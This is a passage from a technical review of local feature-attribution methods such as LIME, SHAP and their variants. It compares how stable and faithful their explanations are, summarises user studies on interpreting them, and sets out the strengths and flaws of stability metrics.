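|---|---|---|---|
| Iris: LIME | 0.319 | 0.015 | 0.132 |
| Iris: average of two LIME fits | 0.143 | 0.015 | 0.077 |
| Iris: LINEX | 0.044 | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| Medical survey: LIME | 0.005 | 0.158 | 0.214 |
| Medical survey: LINEX | 0.003 | 0.130 | 0.164 |
| Fashion-MNIST: MeLIME | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.277 |
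| Fashion-MNIST: LINEX | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.304 |

LINEX gained stability without losing fidelity on the two tabular data sets, but its infidelity rose a hundredfold on the photographs. The first two measures are weak evidence because shrinking every coefficient automatically reduces the difference between neighbours, and a flat surrogate that matches the model at one point has no infidelity. The last column is better evidence because a surrogate has to describe the model reasonably well to predict other cases.

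Some of the gain on the iris data probably comes from reducing sampling error rather than from removing slopes that really change sign. Both samples were drawn at random from the same set of points, and each explanation of an iris used only ten points. With unlimited points, the two fits would be the same and LINEX would return the ordinary surrogate, unless its limit on the total size of the coefficients changed the result. Even then, similar cases on the rippled line would still get different slopes.

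The samples should come from neighbourhoods of different widths to detect a slope that changes sign. In another of the paper's synthetic examples, the narrow fit gave one feature a slope of −0.033 and the wide fit gave 0.084. Pooling the samples gave 0.029, while LINEX gave 0. For the rippled line, combining $s=0.05$ with $s=0.2$ gives 1.00 at $x=0$ and 0 at $x=0.157$. The two cases no longer get opposite advice, but the wide neighbourhood alone would give 1.00 for both.

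A zero from LINEX is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a feature has no effect or that its effect changes direction nearby. This matters most close to a decision boundary. In six photographs that appeared to lie near one, masking the pixels MeLIME ranked highest changed the predicted class every time, for instance from sneaker to sandal, while masking LINEX's top pixels never did. Over the whole test, however, LINEX's top pixels affected the predictions more than MeLIME's.

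LINEX makes the same number of queries as LIME and takes about 2.5 times as long to run.

### Finding regions that share an explanation

A method can look for regions in which the model behaves consistently, instead of using one width everywhere. When Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, halved LIME's width on German credit records, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. Their alternative, R-LOCO, gives every case in a region the same explanation.

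1. It trains one model on all the features, and one more for each feature with that feature left out.
2. For each record and feature, it calculates how much worse the prediction is without the feature.
3. It groups records with similar lists of these scores and averages the scores within each group.
4. It assigns a new case to the closest group and returns that group's averages.

Grouping by scores can bring together records that look different but for which the model uses the same features. One test model was $x_1+x_2$ when $x_6 \le 0$ and $x_3+x_4$ otherwise. R-LOCO's two highest-ranked features were correct 97% of the time, against 53% for LIME and 41% for SHAP. On a harder model with interactions, R-LOCO was correct 67% of the time, but 94% when Amoukou and Brunel supplied the correct groups, so most of its errors came from the grouping.

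SHAP's 41% is suspiciously low. When $x_6$ is negative, the exact SHAP scores are $0.75x_1$, $0.75x_2$, $0.25x_3$ and $0.25x_4$. As Amoukou and Brunel argue, SHAP credits two features that have no effect on the case, but ranking these scores by size should still pick the right features about 80% of the time. The test may have differed from its description, so the size of R-LOCO's lead is uncertain.

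R-LOCO shares DLIME's weakness at borders, where two similar cases can get completely different explanations. Amoukou and Brunel argue that regions avoid the instability of explanations for single points, but they do not measure how much explanations differ between similar cases.

The scores also differ from slopes in that they measure how much a feature helps the prediction but not the direction of its effect. For the model $x_2\cdot\mathrm{sign}(x_1)$, R-LOCO cannot distinguish cases where raising $x_2$ raises the output from those where it lowers it. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding signed scores to fix this. The method also relies on newly trained models, so if two features carry nearly the same information, leaving one out barely hurts the prediction and both can score low, even if the original model depends heavily on one of them.

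R-LOCO spends most of its computing time on preparation. On California housing data, it took 33.5 seconds to prepare and 0.03 seconds to explain the test cases, while LIME took 34.7 seconds to explain them.

#### Reporting a range

Several linear models may fit a region almost equally well. If income and tax paid rise together, one surrogate may attribute the prediction to income and another to tax, and a tiny change in the case can change which one fits best. *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* (Tohidian, Hill and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called ℓ-MCR, which first finds a neighbourhood where the model or the data behave consistently, then considers all the near-optimal models there.

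The second step uses model class reliance, a measure described in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). It takes every model whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's and finds the lowest and highest reliance on each feature. In the example, reliance on income and reliance on tax might each range from almost none to heavy. Two similar applicants should get overlapping ranges even if their best-fitting surrogates differ. However, the answer is less definite, and the range shows what a good model could rely on, which may be more than the lender's model does.

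Tohidian and colleagues prove that their method reliably detects suitable neighbourhoods as the amount of data grows. In their experiments, it found local patterns that global methods missed.

### Letting the surrogate curve

A nonlinear surrogate may fit a wider neighbourhood than a linear one, so the neighbourhoods of similar cases can overlap more. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, build such a surrogate from hinge functions like $\max(0,x-t)$, which are zero up to $t$ and then rise linearly. Their method, HF-LIME, samples inside the neighbourhood.

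Across five data sets, three types of model and six widths, HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. Much of this improvement comes from better sampling, since LEMON, which samples in the same way but fits a linear surrogate, had an error 47% lower than LIME's. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's, which is a fairer measure of what the bends in its surrogate add.

The benefit varied widely. For a random forest on diabetes records at LIME's default width, the error fell from 0.100 with LEMON to 0.062. For a neural network on the same records it fell only from 0.145 to 0.139, and for a neural network on breast cancer records it rose from 0.228 to 0.287.

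Shrestha and colleagues also report better "stability", by which they mean that the size of the error varied less from case to case. They did not compare the explanations of similar cases. A curved surrogate could help those explanations agree if the user sees the whole curve, because two similar cases would then be two points on nearly the same curve, even if the slopes there differ.

Reducing the curve to one score per feature loses that benefit. HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all the hinges involving a feature. If it adds them, the score can be badly misleading. For example, the straight line $x-t$ equals $\max(0,x-t)-\max(0,t-x)$, whose coefficients are 1 and −1, so a feature with this effect would score zero.

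### Training a smoother model

Tan and Tian proved that a robust model gets robust explanations without smoothing. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) derives a simple version of this result for a model $H(w\cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth function and $w$ is a list of weights. The gradient changes by at most $\max|H''|\,\|w\|^2$ per unit of distance, so smaller weights or a less curved $H$ make the explanation more stable.

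Researchers have tried to make explanations of similar images agree by training image classifiers adversarially. At each step, the training program searches for the small change to each image that increases the error most, and trains the network on the altered image. In a second version, they also added a block near the start of the network that blurs its internal feature maps and adds the result to the originals.

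Adversarial training made the explanations for an image and a noisy copy with the same predicted class more similar, and the blurring made them more similar still. But adversarial training alone did worse on relative output stability, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's outputs. The table gives this measure for plain gradients (lower is better), followed by accuracy on unaltered images.

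| Data set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03; 89.9% | 13.12; 79.9% | 11.77; 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33; 90.9% | 2.55; 80.5% | 2.54; 80.8% |
| ImageNette | 2.74; 96.3% | 2.88; 70.8% | 2.77; 66.6% |

Blurring recovered some of the lost output stability, but the ordinary networks still scored best on all three data sets. The same was true for integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image.

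Both results can hold because adversarial training also makes the outputs change less. If it halved the change in the outputs but reduced the change in the explanation by only a quarter, the explanation would be more stable under noise, but the ratio of explanation change to output change would rise by half. Designers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network, depending on whether they care about similar inputs or similar outputs.

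The loss of accuracy is harder to accept. On ImageNette, the two changes together raised the error rate from about 4% to 33%, although they also made the networks more resistant to deliberately altered images. In a study with 65 graduate students, the explanations from the blurred networks got the highest average rating for trust in the model's classification (3.14 out of 5, against 2.02 for ordinary training), even though these networks made more mistakes.

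Bhusal and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP. The approach only works for someone who can retrain the model, and the explanations then apply to the retrained model. A lender that retrains its network may get more stable explanations of future decisions, but those explanations cannot show why the old network refused Alice.

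## What different users expect of an explanation

Alice, the lender's developers and an outside auditor may bring different questions to the same list of scores. Even specialists often misread what these scores measure. In 2022, Dennis Collaris, Hilde Weerts and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology published a survey of 34 data scientists about local "feature importance", a common name for feature attribution. *Data scientists don’t always ask questions persistently enough*, an article about the study in the university's magazine, Cursor, reports that many respondents expected the methods to do things they do not do.

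### Two meanings of importance

A feature can be important because a small change in it would change the prediction. Gradients measure this, and so does LIME when it doesn't use bins. A feature can also be important because the prediction would be different if the model were not given its value. SHAP measures this, using other people's values as the comparison.

Cursor illustrates the difference between gradient and removal scores with a person aged 25. A high gradient score for age means that the prediction would rise as the person got older. A high removal score means only that being 25 affects the prediction, not that the prediction would change at 26. Some respondents expected one score to combine both meanings, which Collaris calls "totally incompatible".

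Suppose a credit score rises by one point for every €1,000 of income up to €40,000 and then stays flat. If incomes are spread evenly between €0 and €80,000, the average score is 30. Because income is the only feature, its removal score is the applicant's credit score minus 30.

| Applicant's income | Effect of an extra €1,000 | Effect of income by removal |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | +1 | −20 |
| €30,000 | +1 | 0 |
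| €60,000 | 0 | +10 |

An applicant on €60,000 who took the removal score as advice would try to earn more, which would change nothing. The applicant on €30,000 would conclude that income does not matter, although a raise would help. At €10,000 the two measures have opposite signs, because the applicant's low income hurts now and raising it would help.

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the property that Alice would need "actionability", meaning that a small change in the value of an important feature affects the prediction. They say that LIME has this property but SHAP does not always have it.

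LIME's default software for tables sorts values into bins, so its coefficient compares being inside the applicant's bin with being outside it. This is closer to removing the feature than to changing it slightly. Even without bins, a wide neighbourhood around the applicant on €60,000 would include incomes below €40,000, and the surrogate would wrongly predict that a small raise helps.

Better charts may not clear up such misunderstandings. In two experiments, Collaris and colleagues showed a total of 546 people SHAP scores for predicted house prices and tested whether they understood the scores' size and sign and how the scores add up to the prediction. Waterfall charts, which stack the scores end to end, worked no better than plain bar charts. Force plots, which place the positive and negative scores on opposing sides, seemed to work worse. Participants' skills and experience made no difference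 to these results. The quiz did not cover whether a small change in a feature would change the price, so it doesn't show whether lay readers make the same mistake as the data scientists.

### How data scientists handle conflicting explanations

People who explain one prediction with several methods often get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed.

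The interviewees did not mind if different methods gave different scores, and all but one thought such scores are not directly comparable. But 21 saw a disagreement if the top features differed, 19 if the signs differed, and 18 if the top features were in a different order. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

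The expectation that explanation methods agree is too strict when the methods measure different things. In the income example, the slope and the removal score differ in sign and order of size, yet both describe the model correctly. Such a disagreement does not show that either method has failed, although sampling error or a poor fit can also cause disagreement.

To find out how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues ran a separate online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for predictions made by a neural network trained on the Compas criminal-justice records. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7%.

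About a third of the reasons participants gave for choosing one explanation over another concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory, how recent it was or how stable it was said to be. In another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in a further 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Relying on intuition is risky because an accurate explanation of a model that behaves strangely will look wrong.

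One pair, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad's averaged gradient, came close to a direct choice between locality and stability. Participants either picked SmoothGrad or picked neither. When participants explained their choices across the study, one wrote, "I have no reason to believe the gradient holds anywhere other than very locally", and another called gradient explanations "more unstable".

This is weak evidence of a preference for wider neighbourhoods. On average, only about eight people saw each of the study's 15 pairs. Participants did not see how either explanation changed between similar cases, so they may have relied on what they had read about the methods.

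Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as choosing the method that was easiest to implement or had the best documentation. Five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no solution, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people. The purpose of the explanation is not among the main reasons in either set of answers.

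### What people say they need

The purposes of explanations vary widely even within one company. In *RATE-Analytics*, Collaris, Pechenizkiy and van Wijk (2024) identified four purposes from discussions with data scientists at Achmea, a Dutch insurer: diagnosing a model's faults, improving the model, supporting a decision, and justifying a decision to customers or regulators.

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked how the requirements for an explanation change with its purpose. They surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI, most of them researchers, and 32 crowd workers with some experience of investing. Each person rated the importance of 12 criteria from 1 to 5 for each purpose. They defined faithfulness as being truthful to how the AI makes its recommendations, and stability as staying consistent across similar cases, which is input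 stability.

The table gives the average ratings, with each criterion's rank among the 12 in brackets. Crowd workers did not rate explanations for improving a model. "Adjusting the system" means changing how it works for oneself, for example through its settings.

| Purpose | Faithfulness: experts | Faithfulness: crowd workers | Stability: experts | Stability: crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
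| Improving the model | 4.61 (1) | – | 4.27 (2) | – |
| Judging what the system can do | 4.09 (4) | 4.12 (4) | 4.00 (5) | 4.12 (5) |
| Supporting a decision | 4.14 (3) | 4.31 (3) | 3.83 (7) | 3.94 (6) |
| Adjusting the system | 4.26 (4) | 4.38 (2) | 4.00 (5) | 4.19 (4) |
| Learning about the subject | 4.20 (2) | 4.28 (2) | 4.17 (3) | 4.38 (1) |
| Auditing the model | 4.54 (1) | 4.78 (1) | 3.83 (6) | 4.12 (5) |

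Faithfulness scored at least as high as stability for every use except learning about the subject, where crowd workers rated stability higher. Liao and colleagues suggest that people who want to learn from a model look for patterns that hold beyond one case, whereas decision support often concerns a single prediction. Faithfulness had its largest lead over stability in auditing, at about 0.7 points in both groups.

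The experts rated stability highly for improving a model, which is surprising given Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's view that explanations for debugging should probably include even noise. One expert commented that it is vital to know how far one can rely on the explanation. That could mean respondents were thinking of instability caused by the explanation method, which helps nobody, rather than real changes in the model, but the survey did not separate the two.

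These ratings do not measure how much faithfulness people would give up for more stability, because respondents rated each criterion separately and could call all of them very important. All the averages in the table lie between 3.8 and 4.8. Liao and colleagues warn that the samples are small and that opinions may differ from behaviour. The ratings did not vary significantly between five applications, including loans and medical diagnosis, but only about seven experts rated each application.

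The list of criteria did not include locality. The closest criterion was "translucence", whether an explanation states its limitations, such as the conditions under which it holds. Translucence averaged 4.27 over all purposes, just below faithfulness (4.31) and above stability (4.05). For a local explanation, those conditions include how far from the case it applies. Users might therefore accept a narrow explanation more readily if it stated its range, but nobody in the survey saw such an explanation.

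None of the criteria covered stability across repeated runs on the same case either. Users presumably want it for every purpose, since they can't learn anything about the model from differences between those runs.

### What helps people complete a task

An experiment can test whether the properties people ask for actually help them. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) first simulated such an experiment and then ran part of it with people, a procedure they call XAIsim2real.

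Instead of comparing LIME with SHAP, they constructed feature attributions with chosen properties:

- A faithful explanation reproduced the model's behaviour near the case as accurately as possible.
- A robust explanation gave similar cases the same scores, and was as accurate as that allowed.
- A sparse explanation gave most features a score of zero.
- A fourth kind was both sparse and robust.

They also wrote the models themselves so that these properties would conflict. One model resembled the rippled line discussed earlier. Its faithful explanation followed the ripple, and its robust explanation followed the overall trend.

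The simulated users were decision trees, at most two levels deep, that learned each task from ten examples. Nofshin and colleagues ran them on 18 combinations of task, model and capacity for mental arithmetic. They then picked four combinations with clear differences between explanations and tested those on people.

The participants acted as medical staff treating aliens, so knowledge of human medicine could not help them. The explanations appeared as advice from an alien researcher. Of 287 people recruited online, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left a median of 10 participants for each explanation and task. Each participant practised on 10 cases and answered questions about 30 more.

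| Task | Best in simulation | All participants | Better-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the doctor use a forbidden trait? | Faithful | Faithful beat all the others | Faithful beat all the others |
| Will the risk score rise or fall after one measurement changes? | Robust | Robust beat sparse, but not clearly faithful | Robust beat all the others |
| Is the alien healthy? | Faithful and sparse | Faithful beat sparse-and-robust | Faithful also beat robust |
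| Is the alien healthy? (under time pressure) | Sparse | No clear differences | Sparse beat faithful |

The simulation had predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven appeared among all participants and 13 among the better-scoring half, and none went in the opposite direction. The result for the better-scoring half deserves less weight because Nofshin and colleagues chose the better half of each group using the same scores they then compared. This removed the low scorers and narrowed the spread within each group, which made differences look clearer than they were.

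The result for the forbidden trait is the most convincing, because it held for all participants. The model's dependence on the trait was often small, with a score of around 0.05, and the other explanations could miss it. Stability did not help someone who needed to know whether the model had used a specific feature in a specific case.

The risk-score task comes closest to testing locality against stability. Participants had to predict the effect of changing one measurement, and the trend was a better guide than the slope at the exact case. As with the rippled line, a small enough change should favour the faithful explanation. The experiment compared only the two extremes, so a moderately wide neighbourhood might have done better than either.

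Participants given robust explanations often ignored them and worked out their own rules from the practice cases. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that explanations that never changed were easier to ignore, which left people free to study the measurements. Some of the benefit of robust explanations may therefore have come from having less to read rather than from their content.

Users may also dislike explanations that hardly vary. Nofshin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues in which experts liked LIME's explanations least because they varied the least. Someone reviewing many cases learns little about any of them from an explanation that is always the same.

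None of these studies showed users the trade-off between locality and stability and asked them to weigh the two. The surveys collected separate ratings, and Nofshin and colleagues assigned each participant one kind of explanation.

### Scope, trust and expertise

More recent experiments have compared explanations of a single case with descriptions of the whole model. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two online experiments in which people made decisions using a model's predictions. Of the 242 participants, 146 judged loan applications and 96 screened job candidates. Some saw feature scores for the case, and others saw rules or summaries that the paper calls model-centric.

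When the model was right, feature scores for the case raised the odds of a correct decision by 46% compared with the model-centric explanations. The model's stated confidence had a much larger effect, and high confidence almost tripled the odds. These results are based on 1,066 decisions.

When the model was wrong and reported low confidence, feature scores made people who enjoy effortful thinking more likely to copy its mistake and other people less likely to. This pattern comes from only 133 decisions and was barely statistically significant, so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs explanations around it.

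In the loan experiment, the model-centric explanations were rules from Anchors, which Krishna and colleagues classify as a local method. The experiment therefore partly compared scores with rules. It did not vary the neighbourhood width, so it cannot show whether a narrow local explanation is more useful than a wide one.

Higher trust is not evidence of a better explanation either, as when Bhusal and colleagues' students put more trust in less accurate networks.

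Expertise changes how people use explanations, though not always in the expected direction. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore Titanic passenger records using SHAP. Afterwards, the novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%. Chance could easily produce this difference, because the groups were small and the scores varied widely. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

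Novices studied the SHAP plots closely and let them guide their exploration. This helped them remember the details, but they risked relying on the plots too much. Experts were more critical but also more rigid, starting from their own hypotheses and looking at the plots selectively.

Unstable explanations are therefore probably more dangerous for novices. A novice who builds a story around the top-ranked feature will build a different one if the next run ranks another feature first, whereas an expert with a prior hypothesis can check the explanation against it. Naqvi and colleagues did not test this, and the experts in their study were all 30 or under, so they may not represent people with long experience.

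### Four users compared

None of these studies recruited practising clinicians, auditors or people who had been refused something because of a model's prediction. The evidence about these groups comes from people who did similar tasks or imagined themselves in the role. Developers are better represented, since nearly all of Liao and colleagues' experts had experience building models.

| User and question | Nearest measurement | Result |
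|---|---|---|
| Developer: why does the model behave strangely here? | Experts' ratings for improving a model | Faithfulness first, stability second |
| Auditor: did the model use a forbidden feature? | Forbidden-trait task | Faithful explanations worked best |
| Clinician: should I accept this prediction? | Ratings for decision support; experiments on loans and hiring | Faithfulness rated above stability; feature scores for the case helped when the model was right |
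| Refused applicant: what should I change? | Risk-score task | Robust explanations worked best, clearly so only in the better-scoring half |

What follows for each of them is inference from these results and from how the methods work.

A developer looking for a fault has the strongest reason to want a narrow neighbourhood, because a wide one could hide the fault by averaging over it. They still need repeated runs to agree, since otherwise a strange score could be due to random sampling. Agreement between similar cases matters less, because a sudden change between them may be the fault itself.

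A single explanation is rarely enough to show a developer where it stops applying. Collaris and colleagues describe charts that could help by showing how a feature's score changes across its range of values. In a survey, 22 machine-learning and visualisation specialists gave more correct answers, in less time, with these charts than with earlier ones.

The forbidden-trait result supports giving auditors faithful explanations, but an explanation can be faithful to the model's local slope and still miss a trait the model uses. Nofshin and colleagues counted a trait as used if removing it would change the output. A random forest's output is flat around most cases, so a very narrow surrogate could give group membership a score of zero even if the forest refuses everyone from a certain group. An auditor who relied on that score would clear a discriminatory model. A measure based on removal, or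 a neighbourhood wide enough to include people from other groups, would be safer.

Auditors also have reason to distrust smoothing. An explanation averaged over two nearly identical applicants would hide any difference in their treatment, which may be what the audit should find. Completeness came third in both groups' ratings for auditing, which suggests that an auditor needs explanations of many decisions, not just an accurate explanation of one.

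A clinician usually has to make a decision about one patient in little time. Respondents in Liao and colleagues' survey rated communicating uncertainty highest for decision support, and ease of understanding mattered more for that purpose than for most others. The better-scoring half of Nofshin and colleagues' participants did better under time pressure with sparse explanations than with faithful ones. A short list of reasons with the model's confidence may therefore be more useful to a clinician than an exact slope for every measurement.

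Blood pressure varies from one reading to the next, so measurement error is a reason for some smoothing here too. But if the model really gives two similar patients different predictions, the clinician may need a warning that the prediction is fragile, which a smooth explanation alone would not provide.

A refused applicant needs to know what would happen if they changed something. Removal-based scores can be wrong about this even when they are perfectly stable, as with the applicant on €60,000. The slope has to hold for a change the person could realistically make, such as borrowing €2,000 less, so a neighbourhood much smaller than that change is of little use. The applicant also needs to know whether the change is large enough to reverse the decision, and the slope alone is not enough to work that out.

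Stability between similar cases matters to this user in a practical way that it doesn't for the others. If Alice follows the advice and applies again, her new application will be one of those similar cases. If its explanation implies the opposite advice, she may have changed her plans for nothing.

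## What stability and adherence scores do and do not show

A lender has to measure how stable and accurate its explanations are before it can tell Alice that her explanation will still hold for her next application. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the published measures into 41 groups and found no standard procedure for using them. Several common scores can also rank a worse explanation above a better one.

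### When the model itself changes

The local Lipschitz measure gives an accurate explanation a bad score for changing where the model's own behaviour changes. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, propose three replacements, which all have the form

$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{\left\|\dfrac{e_x-e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|}{\max(\Delta,\;\epsilon_{\min})}.$$

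The top line is the percentage change in the explanation $e$, feature by feature. The maximum covers slightly altered copies $x'$ that the model puts in the same class as $x$, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Higher values mean less stability. Only the comparison $\Delta$ differs:

- Relative input stability uses the percentage change in the input, $\|(x-x')/x\|$.
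- Relative representation stability uses the percentage change in a network's internal activations $\mathcal L$, $\|(\mathcal L_x-\mathcal L_{x'})/\mathcal L_x\|$.
- Relative output stability uses the change in the model's raw output $h$ before it becomes a probability, $\|h(x)-h(x')\|$.

The original objection still applies to the input version. The representation version allows the explanation to change when the network processes two inputs differently, but it requires access to the network's internals. The output version works for a black-box model that returns raw scores. In tests on three tabular data sets, with 50 altered copies of each of 100 cases, SmoothGrad was the most stable of seven methods on the representation and output versions.

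Percentage change treats a change in a feature's score from 0.001 to 0.002 the same as a change from 1 to 2. It is also undefined when a score is zero, as most scores are when LIME may keep only a few features.

Dividing by the change in output also doesn't always prevent an accurate gradient from getting a poor score. On the rippled line $x+0.1\sin(20x)$, the inputs 0.062 and 0.157 have the same output, but the slopes there are 1.64 and −1. The denominator falls to $\epsilon_{\min}$ while the gradient changes, so the correct explanation gets a very poor score.

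#### Checking the explanations against the outputs

Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, take a different approach with Local Surrogate Stability (LSS). They treat each explanation as the slopes of a linear surrogate that passes through the model's output at its own case:

$$E_x(y)=e_x\cdot(y-x)+f(x).$$

They then compare the surrogates of two neighbouring cases at the midpoint $m$ between them:

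$$\mathrm{LSS}(x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|<\varepsilon}\frac{|E_x(m)-E_{x'}(m)|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

Substituting the surrogates into the top line gives

$$\left|\tfrac12(e_x+e_{x'})\cdot(x'-x)-\bigl(f(x')-f(x)\bigr)\right|.$$

LSS measures how well the average of the two explanations predicts the actual change in output. The explanations can differ by any amount, provided that the model's behaviour differs to match. The table compares the two measures on the rippled line at $x=0$, with neighbours up to 0.1 away. Lower scores are better for both.

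| Explanation | Local Lipschitz measure | LSS |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 28 | 0.33 |
| Gradient averaged with s = 0.1 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| A slope of 1 for every case | 0 | 2.0 |
| A slope of 0 for every case | 0 | 3.0 |

The two measures rank the explanations in opposite orders. Xu-Darme and colleagues found a similar conflict when they explained an image classifier's predictions for 50 photographs. They included two dummy methods that each return the same map for every photograph. Both got perfect Lipschitz scores but did badly on LSS.

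LSS ranked the seven real methods in the same order as an existing measure of how well an explanation predicts nearby outputs. The rearranged formula shows why the rankings match. LSS is closer to an adherence score than to a stability score, so a good value does not mean that similar cases receive similar explanations. Like adherence scores, LSS also favours very small steps, since the averaged gradient's value of 1.7 comes from neighbours very close to the case.

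### The same method on six models

A stability score also depends on which model the method explains. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied one explanation method to six language models that classified news articles and reviews. The method removes each word in turn and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls. It uses no random sampling, so repeated runs give the same result.

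They then edited the texts, for instance by adding typos or by deleting or shuffling words, and generated new explanations. Top-5 overlap is the Jaccard index of the five highest-scoring words before and after the edit.

| Model | Parameters | Top-5 overlap | Top word changed | Top word changed, same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (encoder) | 110 million | 0.62 | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa (encoder) | 125 million | 0.60 | 46.5% | 46.5% |
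| Qwen 2.5 (decoder) | 7 billion | 0.85 | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (decoder) | 8 billion | 0.85 | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (decoder) | 14 billion | 0.87 | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (decoder) | 70 billion | 0.89 | 8.3% | 7.5% |

Encoder models such as BERT read the whole text at once and output a class, while decoder models such as Llama generate text piece by piece. The method would seem unstable if tested only on BERT but fairly stable if tested only on Llama. Changing the method mattered much less. On a small set of BERT's predictions, the overlap was 0.55 for word removal and 0.51 for LIME.

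The cause of the gap is unclear. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their decoders are also far larger than their encoders, so the study cannot separate the effects of size and design. The last column shows that changed predictions explain little of the gap. Confidence could explain more, because if a model assigns its answer a probability close to 1 whichever word is missing, every word gets a tiny score and a typo can easily change their ranking. The encoders almost never changed their predictions after an edit, which would fit this explanation, but the study did not compare models at equal confidence.

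Stability scores also depend on the kind of edit. After word deletions, the top word changed in 83% of the encoders' explanations and 20% of the decoders'. After edits that preserved the meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms, it changed in about 3% of the encoders' explanations and about 2% of the decoders'. Two stability scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same model and the same kind of edit.

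### When a ratio blows up

A measure that divides by the distance between inputs can become very large because of a trivial change. *Combination of Weak Learners eXplanations to Improve Random Forest eXplicability Robustness* (Pala and García-Cuesta, 2024) shows how this happens with SHAP on tree-based models. SHAP scores stay constant while an input follows the same branches, then jump when even one tree in the forest sends it down a different branch.

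If the explanation jumps by $J$ at a distance $t$ from the case, the ratio just beyond the jump is $J/t$. A negligible jump very close to the case can therefore outweigh a large one slightly farther away. Pala and García-Cuesta replace the maximum with an average:

$$\bar L(x)=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x'\in N}\frac{\|e_x-e_{x'}\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

The set $N$ contains evenly spread points near $x$ that the model puts in the same class. With one feature and points up to 0.01 away on each side, the average is $\frac{J}{0.02}\ln(0.01/t)$. Moving the jump from 0.001 to 0.00001 away from $x$ makes the maximum 100 times as large but only triples the average. With two or more features, the average stays finite however close the jump is to $x$, because so few points lie between the jump and $x$.

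*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) credits an averaged measure to Bhatt and colleagues in 2020, so the idea is older than its use for random forests. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) instead gives low-ranked features less weight in its index, so that changes in the order of features that hardly matter have little effect on the score.

An average stability score can hide a rare but serious problem. If one neighbour in a thousand gets a completely different explanation, the average barely changes, while a thorough search for the maximum would find that neighbour. The average suits a developer comparing methods, but an auditor looking for pairs of similar applicants with conflicting explanations needs the maximum.

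On the wine data, SHAP explanations of a single decision tree had a perfect averaged score of 0.00, compared with 0.55 for a random forest, although the tree classified only 88.9% of the test wines correctly and the forest classified all of them correctly. The tree made so few splits that none lay within 0.01 of a test wine, so its explanations could not change.

### Explanations with no content

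Constant or empty explanations can still get perfect stability scores when the ratio is dropped. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) bases its stability score on the average change in the explanation when small noise is added, without dividing by distance, so an explanation that never changes gets the maximum of 1. Checking whether the explanation contains any information requires a separate test.

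#### Can the features be told apart?

Conti and colleagues developed attribution separability to find out how much of a feature ranking survives repeated runs. They run the method many times on one case, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and measure the distance between the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two features:

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}.$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top-ranked features that are all at least a chosen distance apart. Conti and colleagues set this threshold at 0.9. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a distance of 0.9 means the average scores differ by about 2.7 standard deviations. The two features would then swap places in about 3% of runs, if their errors are independent.

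This shows how far down the list of features the order can be trusted, which the Variables and Coefficients Stability Indices do not measure directly. A group of features can also be reliable even when the order within it is not. On a data set of customers who might leave a company, LIME's top six features were clearly separate from the rest in about 60% of cases, but its top four were clearly separate in only about 30%.

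Separability measures how reliable a feature ranking is, not whether it is correct. It detects an all-zero explanation, because every feature then has the same distribution and the distances are 0. It does not detect a method that always gives the first column a score of 3, the second 2 and the third 1, because, as Conti and colleagues point out, such arbitrary constants reach the maximum. If two features matter equally, a faithful explanation gets a low score.

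#### Do the features predict the model?

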